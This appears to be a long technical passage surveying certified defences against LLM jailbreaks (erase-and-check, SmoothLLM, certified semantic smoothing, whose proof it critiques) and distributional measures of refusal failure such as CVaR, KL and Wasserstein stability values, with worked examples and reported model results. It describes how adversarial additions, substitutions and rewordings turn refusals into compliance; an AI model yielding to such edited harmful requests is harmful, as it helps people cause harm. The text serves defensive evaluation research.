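Two methods from 2023 came before these certificates. One of them, erase-and-check by Kumar and colleagues, deletes tokens instead of masking them. It runs a detector on versions of the prompt with up to a set number of tokens removed, and flags the prompt if the detector flags any version.

If a user hides a harmful request by adding three tokens, and the method tries every way of deleting up to three, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The guarantee therefore holds only if the detector flags the original, and it covers only additions, because deleting tokens can't restore a word that the user has replaced.

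The number of versions to check depends on where the added tokens can be. For a 30-token prompt, deleting up to three tokens gives four versions if the additions can only be at the end, and 4,526 if they can be anywhere.

One flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt, so false alarms are a problem here too. For example, deleting "not" from the harmless prompt "Tell me how not to poison my dog" leaves a harmful request. Chen and colleagues show that their suffix certificate approaches this kind of deletion-based rule as b approaches 1.

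SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, gives each copy to the chat model and follows the majority of the responses. The method applies to the model's own behaviour and doesn't use a separate detector. However, the original analysis doesn't certify individual prompts. It assumes that an attack stops working once more than a certain number of its characters have changed.

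That assumption makes a great difference. Take an added string of 100 characters, each with a 10% chance of changing. If the string stops working after more than 5 changes, random noise disables it in about 94% of copies. If it stops working only after more than 20 changes, noise disables it in fewer than 0.1% of copies. A string of apparently random symbols may well be as fragile as in the first case, but a fluent paraphrase that people can read despite the typos probably isn't. Chen and colleagues don't need this assumption for the character radii they report for SmoothLLM, because they apply the masking-style proof to a detector.

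### Certified semantic smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim a much larger certified radius in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method, certified semantic smoothing, keeps a fixed number of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt and hides the rest. It leaves the system's instructions and formatting untouched. A model trained on such incomplete prompts decides whether to refuse each copy, and the method follows the majority. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

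The proof doesn't support that figure. Let N be the number of user tokens, k the number kept and r the number that an attacker replaces. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This probability has the same role as b^d in the masking proof. In the other copies, a share of 1 − ρ, the attacker might turn every refusal into compliance. Refusal then loses up to 1 − ρ of the vote and compliance gains up to 1 − ρ. To survive, refusal needs a lead over compliance of more than 2(1 − ρ), which is what the proof derives. The theorem instead asks for a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by exactly 1.

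Replacing one token gives a counterexample to the theorem. With 70% of the tokens kept, ρ is 0.3, and the theorem requires a lead of more than 0.4. A model could refuse every copy of the original prompt, so that refusal leads by 1, but comply whenever the new token is visible. The new token is visible in 70% of the copies of the changed prompt, so the majority vote is to comply, even though the theorem guarantees a refusal.

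The condition in the proof would require a lead of more than 1.4, but the lead can't exceed 1. In general, the condition can hold only when ρ is above 0.5. The table compares the largest radius this allows with the median radii in the paper. It also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Largest radius the proof allows | Median radius reported | MMLU accuracy |
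|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

The proof covers more than one substitution only when the model receives so little of the prompt that it answers badly. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the prompt, but the proof certifies nothing at that setting.

The mistaken condition doesn't explain all of the reported figures either. With the paper's 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the condition would allow a radius of at most 7 when the method keeps 70% of the tokens, but the reported median is 8 and the average is 14.6.

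The proof also covers only substitutions, although the paper describes an attacker who can substitute, insert or delete tokens. The proof compares two prompts position by position and assumes that they have the same length, but inserting or deleting a token shifts every token after it.

Cheng and colleagues also ran searches against their system, and the success rate of one well-known optimiser fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result doesn't depend on the theorem, so the defence may still be useful. But the result comes from a search, so it doesn't certify a radius.

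### Scores and certificates without a radius

Other work uses "certificate" for guarantees about a whole collection of inputs. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) proposes one for image classifiers. A generative model produces sample images, and each image gets a guaranteed distance based on how far the correct label's score exceeds the runner-up's. The overall score is the average of these distances. An average of 0.5 could mean that every image has a distance of 0.5, or that half have 1 and half have 0.

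Li, Chen and Ho (2026) apply the approach to language models in *GRE Score*. They generate synthetic text and calculate the margin in the model's refusal scores, without running any attacks. They tested eight models on five topics, including safety and privacy, and describe the result as a "textual robustness certificate". Their ranking of the models was consistent with an attack-based ranking from the TrustLLM benchmark, and the method was five to eight times faster than traditional evaluation. A nearly identical abstract appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 programme, so some of the models may be at least that old.

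Because a refusal margin isn't a distance between prompts, a proof can turn it into a certified radius only by limiting how much the refusal score can change with each edit, as the masking proof does with 1 − b^d. The GRE Score's abstract claims a certificate but doesn't state a radius in words or tokens, and the evaluation concerns generated text from specified datasets, so it gives no value of L(x), the certified radius for a particular request x. Agreement with an attack-based ranking is evidence that the score orders models sensibly, but two rankings can agree even when neither measures how far a prompt must change.

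Some certificates bound the probability of failure instead of the distance to the nearest failure. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues bound the probability that a model gives a catastrophic response in conversations drawn from a stated distribution. That can be more useful than a radius of two tokens to someone who knows what conversations to expect, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for conversations chosen another way.

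*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies the rate at which a guardrail, a model that screens prompts, misses attacks. In one experiment, the target was a rate of at most 10%. When attackers could try up to 100 versions of each prompt and needed only one to get through, the measured rate stayed at or below 7%, compared with 80% for two guardrails whose instructions had been optimised without this target. The certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, so it doesn't guarantee the 7% rate.

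## Measuring risk when the mix of prompts changes

A model's failure rate depends on the mix of prompts it receives, so the rate can change even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model always helps with one kind of harmful request and refuses all the others. Its failure rate is 1% if that kind makes up 1% of requests, and 30% if it makes up 30%. The mix could change because a news story makes people curious about a certain poison, or because a company offers the model to a new group of users.

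An evaluator can calculate how high the rate could go if the mix changed by a limited amount. Distributionally robust risk is the highest expected failure rate over all prompt distributions within a stated distance of a reference distribution. Write pᵢ for the share of prompt i in the reference mix, wᵢ for its share in a new mix, and qᵢ for the probability that the model fails on it. Then

risk at distance r = max { w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ : the mix w is within r of the mix p }.

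The stability value answers the reverse question. It is the smallest distance r at which this risk reaches a chosen level, such as 50%.

The simplest version only reweights prompts that are already in the reference mix. It can make a prompt more or less common, but it can't add a prompt or change its wording. (Shifts that rewrite prompts need a different kind of distance.)

### Limiting each prompt's weight

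One way to limit the change in the mix is to cap how much each prompt's weight can grow. For example, if a mix has 100 equally common prompts and ten of them always fail, each prompt has a weight of 1% and the failure rate is 10%. If no prompt can have more than five times its original weight, the worst mix gives each of the ten failing prompts a weight of 5%, which raises the failure rate to 50%.

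Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives the same answer. CVaR is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the prompts, made up of those with the worst results. Loss measures how bad a result is, and here it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a refusal. The worst 20 of the 100 prompts are the ten failures and any ten refusals, so their average loss is 50%.

The two calculations agree whenever the cap is 1 divided by the fraction, as 5 is 1/0.2. The worst possible mix puts the maximum weight on the prompts with the highest losses until the weights add up to 100%, which is the same as averaging over the worst fraction. For a model with failure rate a, and losses of only 0 or 1,

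CVaR over the worst fraction s = a / s, up to a maximum of 100%.

Some papers define CVaR as the average of every loss at or above the value at risk, which is the smallest loss in the worst fraction. This can give the wrong result when many prompts have the same loss. In the example, the value at risk is 0, so the average includes all 100 prompts and comes to 10% instead of 50%. When every loss is 0 or 1, sorting the prompts and averaging the worst 20 is safer.

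### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence limits the change in the whole mix instead of the change in each prompt:

KL = w₁ ln(w₁/p₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/p₂) + … + wₙ ln(wₙ/pₙ).

The divergence between the two mixes is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which give bits, so evaluators need to state the unit.

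The smallest shift that reaches a given failure rate multiplies the weights of all the failing prompts by one factor and the weights of all the refused prompts by another. Uneven changes within either group would add to the divergence without adding failures. The sum therefore reduces to two terms. To move the failure rate from a to b, the smallest divergence is

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

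For a model that fails on 10% of prompts, the smallest shift that yields 50% failures is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats.

Starting from a failure rate of 1%, it is 1.61 nats.

A higher stability value means that a batch of prompts drawn at random from the reference mix is less likely to contain at least 50% failing prompts. For a batch of n prompts, the chance of this is at most e raised to the power −n × KL, where KL is the stability value. For ten prompts, that limit is 0.6% when the stability value is 0.51, and about 1 in 10 million when it is 1.61.

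### What reweighting leaves out

The table gives both measures for four failure rates:

| Failure rate | CVaR over the worst 20% | Smallest KL shift to 50% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1.61 nats |
| 5% | 25% | 0.83 nats |
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 nats |
| 20% | 100% | 0.22 nats |

The second and third columns can be calculated from the first. When every loss is 0 or 1, both measures depend only on the failure rate, so they never rank two models differently than refusal rates do. Models A and B in the earlier invented example both refused 90% of the original requests, so they have the same CVaR and stability value, although one stopped refusing after much smaller edits than the other. A model that refuses every prompt in the set gets a CVaR of 0 and an infinite stability value, however badly it would do on other prompts.

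Reweighting is more informative when losses are graded. Suppose model C always fails on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the rest, while model D fails 10% of the time on every prompt. Both have an expected failure rate of 10%. If each prompt's loss is its failure probability, CVaR over the worst 20% of prompts is 50% for model C but 10% for model D, whose expected failure rate is the same under any mix of these prompts.

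To see this difference, the evaluator needs many responses to each prompt. With one response each, about ten prompts would fail for either model, and both would have a measured CVaR of about 50%. Even with ten responses each, model D's measured CVaR would be about 24%, because the prompts picked as worst would be those that happened to fail two or more times. The evaluator can avoid this error by using one set of responses to choose the worst prompts and a new set to measure their failure rate.

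Fixing groups of prompts in advance also helps. Suppose a test set has five equally common topics. Model E fails on 10% of the prompts in each topic, while model F fails on half the prompts in one topic and none elsewhere. Both fail on 10% overall. If the mix of topics can change, but no topic can more than double its share, model E's failure rate stays at 10%, while model F's can rise to 20%.

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, the failure rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o differed by less than one percentage point overall, but by eight points on requests for ransomware text. The evaluator must choose the groups of prompts before seeing the results, because otherwise anyone could define a group as "the prompts that failed" and get a failure rate of 100%.

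### CVaR in practice

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses CVaR with graded losses to score eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. The scores measure social harm in the responses, not failed refusals, and a model can lower its score by refusing.

Three judge models rated each response from 0 to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. With h₁ to h₄ for the combined ratings, where higher is worse, the score for a prompt is essentially

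−ln[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)].

Four ratings of 0.5 give a score of 2.77. The table lists each model's average score over all the prompts and over its worst 5%, which is about 45 prompts:

| Model | All prompts | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 |
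| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. That difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals for their worst-5% scores overlap (3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83). gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although Abhishek and colleagues present them as an example of a "decision flip".

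The paper also claims that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail (the worst results). But the only adjacent models in the table with a twofold difference in the tail are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their overall averages differ nearly threefold.

The rankings are so similar partly because the ordinary average already reflects the worst prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst 5% of prompts contribute more than half of that average. CVaR might change more rankings for refusals, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it.

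The experiment supports the concern about changing prompt mixes. Differences between prompts explained 25.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 13.9% for differences between models.

### Allowing for a small sample

CVaR magnifies sampling error. Suppose 50 of 500 randomly drawn prompts fail. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 15.5%. The measured CVaR over the worst 20% of prompts is 50%, but a failure rate of 15.5% would raise it to 77%.

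Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, provide upper bounds of this kind for the average loss, value at risk and CVaR. Their method helps a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message:

1. Draw a random sample of user prompts from the mix that the chatbot will face.
2. Generate responses with each candidate system prompt and score their losses.
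3. Sort the losses and calculate a curve that, with a chosen level of confidence, lies on or above the true loss at every percentile.
4. Average the part of that curve that covers the worst fraction to get an upper bound on CVaR.
5. Keep the system prompts whose bound is below a chosen limit.

One experiment tested 20 system prompts on Flan-T5-XXL, an older model with 11 billion parameters, using 3,500 user prompts. The target was 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. On new test data, the system prompt with the best helpfulness score missed this target, while the one chosen with the bound met it. The loss was a toxicity score assigned by a program, so the experiment doesn't measure refusals, and politely worded harmful instructions could still get a low score.

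The bound assumes that the sample comes from the same mix of prompts the model will receive in use. Zollo and colleagues also tried to correct for a known shift, from ordinary chat prompts to prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful responses. They had about 40,000 scored ordinary prompts and 39,000 unscored hostile ones. A classifier estimated how much more common each ordinary prompt would be in the hostile mix, and they resampled the scored prompts to match.

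The uncorrected bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, below the measured value of 0.00083, so it failed. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly 19 times the measured value.

This correction covers one new mix from which the evaluator already has examples, whereas distributionally robust risk covers every mix within a stated distance. The correction assumes that each prompt has the same losses in both mixes, and it works poorly if the hostile mix contains kinds of prompts that hardly ever appear in the ordinary one.

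### Estimating rare failures

Reweighting can't reveal failures that never appear in the sample, and even rare failures matter when a model is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

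A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it or because a given prompt rarely produces it. Most of the 2026 methods deal with the second case, in which the prompt stays the same and the responses vary. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling is one of these methods, and its main results concern refusals.

Liu and colleagues propose Weighted Ensemble, a method that generates many responses in parallel without needing an altered copy of the model. It pauses the responses at set points and groups them, using the model's internal activity or a harm score to estimate how they will turn out. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some from large ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

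Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 1%, and only two look likely to end in failure. The method might continue with a total of 50 copies of those two, which share a weight of 2%, and 50 of the others, which share 98%. Each copy in the first group then has a weight of 0.04%. If five of these copies end in failure and no other response does, the estimated failure probability is 0.2%.

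Liu and colleagues tested this method and importance sampling on refusals, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and Llama 3.1 8B. Each estimate used 1,024 responses, and the table gives averages over five runs:

| Type of request | 10,000 direct samples | Weighted Ensemble | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% |
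| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

Weighted Ensemble came closer to the direct estimate each time. Importance sampling relies on an altered model that fails more often than the original, but in this test the altered model failed less often for two of the three types (2.3% instead of 2.6%, and 1.9% instead of 3.8%). Importance sampling might have done much better with better settings.

The table also doesn't show that Weighted Ensemble saves samples. Its estimates differed from the three reference values by 14%, 16% and 26%. The average of five ordinary runs of 1,024 responses each would have a standard error of about 9%, 7% and 28% of those values. Direct sampling works about as well here because these failures are common enough.

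The method had a clearer advantage on a much rarer event, in which a tiny model continues a children's story with toxic text. The probability of this was about 1 in 80,000. The best version of the method was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, but a version that grouped responses only by toxicity score was less efficient.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report much larger savings, but for events other than refusals. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the event more often, sample from the copy and weight the results as in ordinary importance sampling. The training also penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. Without that penalty, the copy might learn to produce the event in one way and rarely produce it in others, and a single response of one of those rarer kinds would then get an enormous weight.

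For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation used for training. An event here meant that particular tokens appeared in the output. The estimates are still rough. For GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

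Finding a good training signal for a harmful response may be harder than finding one for a particular token. Yang and colleagues' approach has the advantage that it doesn't need examples of the failure to begin with, unlike importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) searches for rare responses by repeatedly editing a completed text and accepting or rejecting each edit. Its experiments measured readability. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

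Other methods vary the prompts instead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often random inputs make one particular token the model's top choice. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies whole responses that are very long or very repetitive. Neither result concerns refusals.

Eshra and colleagues start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most extreme responses. They generate variations of those 100, accept only variations that are at least as extreme as the cut-off, and repeat the process with the new set. Each round represents a tenth of the one before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, three rounds of selection led to a set in which 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

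0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

This took 3,700 prompts. Drawing the same number of prompts directly would produce only one such response on average. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in four test cases, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for probabilities far below the range they checked.

### Choosing the reference distribution

Adding easy prompts to a test set can make a model's tail risk look lower even though the model has not changed. If an evaluator starts with 100 prompts and adds 100 that the model always refuses, a failure rate of 10% becomes 5%, CVaR over the worst 20% falls from 50% to 25%, and the KL stability value rises from 0.51 to 0.83 nats.

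Changing the mix of prompts can greatly change the estimated risk, as experiments by Eshra and colleagues show. They built their random prompts from the token embeddings of a second language model, and changing that model changed the mix. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a very long response was 54.5% with one mix and 0.93% with another.

The choice of prompt mix can also affect comparisons between models. With one mix, the probability of a highly repetitive response was similar for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (5.7%) and Qwen3.8 27B (5.0%). With another, it was about seven times as high for Nemotron (0.61%) as for Qwen (0.09%). Neither mix represents what people type. A provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

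Forecasts also depend on the mix of prompts. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one new prompt in a set will have a failure probability above some level, using the same formula that gives the chance of at least one failure in k responses. If one prompt in 1,000 is above that level, the chance that a set of 1,000 new prompts includes at least one is 63%, but it drops to 1% if real users send such prompts only once in 100,000.

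Their forecasts matched the results on unseen prompts well, but the test was fairly easy. They made 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and divided the 7,725 prompts at random, using 30% for the forecast and 70% to check it. Nearly every request therefore had rewordings in both sets. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already sampled, but the experiment didn't test a change in what people ask for.

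## Measuring how far the prompts themselves must move

People also change how they word their requests, and KL divergence can't measure that. If even one user in a million sends a prompt that was not in the reference mix, the divergence is infinite, whether the new prompt differs from an old one by a single letter or by every word. An evaluator instead needs a distance between mixes that accounts for how far apart the prompts are.

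Optimal transport measures how far apart two mixes of prompt wordings are by finding the least total movement that turns one into the other. Moving some users from one wording to another adds to this total their share of the mix times the distance between the wordings.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users send wording P and half send wording Q. Later, 20% send P, 50% send Q and 30% send a new wording, R. Changing P into either Q or R takes four word edits, and changing Q into R takes one. Moving 30% of users straight from P to R takes an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 edits per prompt. Moving 30% from P to Q and another 30% from Q to R gives the same final mix but takes 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5. No plan takes fewer edits than the first, so the distance between the two mixes is 1.2.

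Write m(x, x′) for the share of the mix that a plan moves from prompt x to prompt x′. The distance is then

W = min { sum of m(x, x′) × D(x, x′) },

where the minimum is over every plan that turns the first mix into the second. This is the Wasserstein distance, and a Wasserstein ball is the set of all mixes within a given Wasserstein distance of the reference mix. The radius of the ball is a budget for rewording, in edited words per prompt.

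Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, use such balls to study classifiers and assign an infinite distance to any change in the correct label. A test of refusals needs a similar rule that makes D infinite for inadmissible prompts. Without it, the optimal plan might turn a request that the model refuses into a different harmful request that it already answers.

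### One curve, two readings

With that rule, the failure distances are enough to calculate how far a mix must move. The two invented models from the first section each received ten equally common requests. Model A stopped refusing at distances of 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 edited words, and model B at 0, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. Each model always refused its other three requests.

For a failure rate of 50%, five of the ten requests have to fail. The cheapest plan uses the five smallest failure distances:

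- Model A: (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 edited words per request
- Model B: (0 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 6) / 10 = 2.1 edited words per request

These are the models' stability values for a 50% failure rate. Users would have to change their wording about four times as much to bring model B to that level, although both models refuse 90% of the original requests and an unlimited search would report an attack success rate of 70% for both. The same calculation for other failure rates gives a curve:

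| Failure rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: edited words per request | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | infinite |
| Model B: edited words per request | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | infinite |

The table gives the stability value for each failure rate. It can also be read in reverse to find the distributionally robust risk, which is the worst failure rate that a given budget can produce. With a budget of 1.0, model A's worst failure rate is 70%.

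Model B's worst rate for the same budget falls between two columns. Using 0.9 brings the rate to 30%. The next request fails at six words, and the remaining 0.1 lets one-sixth of the people who send it reword it. That adds 1.7 percentage points, for a worst rate of 31.7%.

An evaluator who has already drawn the robustness curve can compute the stability value from it without further tests. For a failure rate of 50%, the value equals the area below the curve and above the horizontal line at 50%. Model A's curve is at 90% for the first word of distance and 60% for the second, so its stability value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

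### An average budget allows more than a fixed radius

A point on the robustness curve limits how far each prompt can move. A Wasserstein budget limits only the average distance, so some prompts can move a long way while others don't move at all.

| Limit on rewording | Model A's worst failure rate | Model B's worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt moves more than 2 words | 60% | 10% |
| Prompts move 2 words on average | 70% | 48% |

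The average budget permits every shift that the fixed radius permits, so it always gives a failure rate at least as high. Le and colleagues argue that standard evaluations of classifiers therefore overestimate robustness. The attacks in those evaluations keep every input within a fixed radius, while the proofs that researchers compare with them cover an average budget.

A fixed radius is better for studying what one user can achieve with a small edit, while an average budget is better for studying a population in which most people keep their old wording and a few rewrite it completely.

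Another option is to let a small share of the prompts change without limit. Chao and Dobriban (2023) contrast this approach, known as Huber contamination, with Wasserstein shifts, in which every data point may move slightly. If users could replace any tenth of the ten-request mix with other admissible wordings, the failure rate would rise from 10% to 20% for both models. Contamination doesn't distinguish the models because it doesn't account for how far the replaced prompts have moved.

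The calculation so far treats each prompt as one that either fails or doesn't. If prompts have failure probabilities instead, the worst mix may not use the nearest failure. Suppose a request makes up 10% of the mix and never fails in its original wording. One rewording, one word away, fails 20% of the time, and a second, three words away, fails 90% of the time. Replacing every copy of the request with the first rewording adds 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate and changes an average of 0.1 words per prompt across the mix, or 20 points per edited word. Using the second adds 9 points and changes an average of 0.3 words, or 30 points per edited word. The second rewording adds more failures per edited word, even though a failure threshold of 10% would give the request a failure distance of 1.

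### Fixing the failure rate first

The idea of finding the smallest harmful shift came from work on reweighting. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines stability as the smallest KL divergence that raises a system's expected loss to a chosen level. The paper fixes the loss because engineers can usually say how much loss would be intolerable, but find it much harder to name a plausible size for a future shift. Similarly, a developer may well know that a 5% failure rate for refusals is too high without knowing whether users' wording will change by 0.3 or 3 words per request.

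One of their examples is similar to the comparison of models A and B. Two classifiers that predict people's use of healthcare had almost identical accuracy on new data from 2015, the year of their training data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

Namkoong and colleagues also prove that stability becomes harder to estimate as the chosen loss rises. For losses that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data when the chosen level is 2, but about sixteen times as much when it is 4. The result assumes losses can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to failure rates, which can't exceed 100%. But a high failure rate causes a related problem in the transport version, because the stability value then depends on distant failures, and a search has more wordings to cover at greater distances.

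Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put a similar measure on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is

s = exp(−KL),

where KL is the smallest divergence that brings a statistic to zero. They developed it to find out how easily a change in the population could reverse the sign of a statistical result. They call s the "stability value", but it runs in the opposite direction to the stability value used here, because an s near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough.

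They tried it on Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that give nearly identical results in a standard regression. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.00217 in every set, but the s-value is 0.465 for the first set and 0.63 for the second, so a smaller shift would bring the second slope to zero.

The scale also works for refusals if the statistic is the failure rate minus 50%. If a model fails on 10% of prompts, the prompts must shift by 0.51 nats for the failure rate to reach 50%, which gives s = 0.60. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, so this model is at their limit. They base that limit on their own experience and say a threshold should depend on how much change one expects between settings.

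### Putting a price on rewording and reweighting

Real shifts involve both kinds of change at once. A news story can make one request more common and also change how people phrase it. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine the two in a single cost. If a prompt x becomes x′, and its weight in the mix becomes w times the original, the cost is

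θ₁ × w × D(x, x′) + θ₂ × (w ln w − w + 1).

The first term penalizes rewording and the second penalizes reweighting. The second term's average over the whole mix is θ₂ times the KL divergence. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ must satisfy 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ = c for some constant c, so lowering one raises the other. An infinite θ₁ rules out rewording and gives the measure that Namkoong and colleagues use, while an infinite θ₂ rules out reweighting and leaves only transport.

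Searching through every possible mix would be hopeless, but Blanchet and colleagues prove that the answer comes from an equivalent problem with a single unknown, known as the dual. When each prompt either fails or doesn't, the stability value for a failure rate b is

max over h ≥ 0 of { h × b − θ₂ × ln( average of exp( g(x) / θ₂ ) ) },

where g(x) = h − θ₁ × d(x), or 0 if that is negative.

Here h is a reward for each failure, and d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest failure. Rewording a request is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds the penalty for reaching its nearest failure. Once the penalties and b are set, the formula depends on a model only through its failure distances.

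With c = 1, the formula gives these stability values for models A and B at a failure rate of 50%:

| Changes allowed | θ₁ | θ₂ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording only | 1 | infinite | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Reweighting only | infinite | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the weights given to the changes differ from row to row. Model A's value can therefore rise when both kinds of change become available.

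In the middle row, the smallest shift for model A combines rewording and reweighting. It changes one word in each of the three requests that fail at a distance of 1, and raises the share of the request that already fails from 10% to 24%. Those four requests then make up half of the mix. Rewording adds 0.52 to the size of the shift and reweighting adds 0.16. For model B, rewording would make the shift larger, so the smallest shift changes no wording and raises the share of the failing request from 10% to 50%.

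Model B's advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of four to a factor of 1.5, and disappears when only reweighting is possible. The mathematics does not determine how many edited words should count as one nat, so an evaluator should report the rewording-only value, whose unit is easy to understand, and give combined values for several pairs of weights for edited words and nats.

Blanchet and colleagues applied the method to predictions of income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. In those tasks the inputs are numbers, and D is a squared distance between them.

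### The version for language models

Three of the same researchers and Jiajin Li, a fourth member of that team, adapted the method to text in 2024. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, keep the reweighting term and the dual formula but replace D with a measure of their own. It multiplies two quantities:

1. the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two prompts, from an OpenAI embedding model
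2. the ratio of their lengths in tokens, with the longer prompt on top

They also ask GPT-4 whether the two prompts represent the same question, and set the cost to infinity if it answers no. This check serves as an admissibility rule, though it doesn't separately test whether a model should still refuse the new prompt.

Nobody can search all possible rewordings, so Liu and colleagues use a limited set of K candidates for each question. The procedure goes like this:

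1. An assisting model, Vicuna 13B, rephrases the question into more challenging versions while trying to keep its meaning.
2. The model under test answers them.
3. GPT-4 judges whether each answer counts as a failure and scores it 1 or 0.
4. The process repeats, building on earlier attempts, until there are K candidates.
5. For any given reward h, the dual formula picks the candidate with the largest value of h × score − θ₁ × cost.
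6. A one-dimensional search finds the h that gives the highest total, which is the stability value.

The last two steps take almost no computation compared with generating and judging the candidates. An evaluator who has saved the judged candidates can therefore recalculate the result for different edit weights or a different failure rate without running the model again.

### Early results

Liu and colleagues ran two tests on open models with about 6 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Vicuna, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. One test used 330 forbidden questions, 30 from each of 11 areas such as malware, fraud and physical harm. The other used 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and counted wrong answers as failures. In some runs they fixed the failure rate at 50% and varied the prices, and in others they set both prices to 2 and varied the failure rate.

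The ranking of the models changed with both choices. Vicuna 13B had a lower attack success rate on the forbidden questions than ChatGLM2 6B, 84.2% against 86.4%, which would make it look slightly safer. But at chosen failure rates between 10% and 20%, Vicuna had the lower stability value. This can happen because the attack success rate counts failures at any distance from the original wording, whereas a stability value for a low failure rate depends mainly on the nearest ones. A model can therefore have fewer failures in total even if its first few are closer to the original wording.

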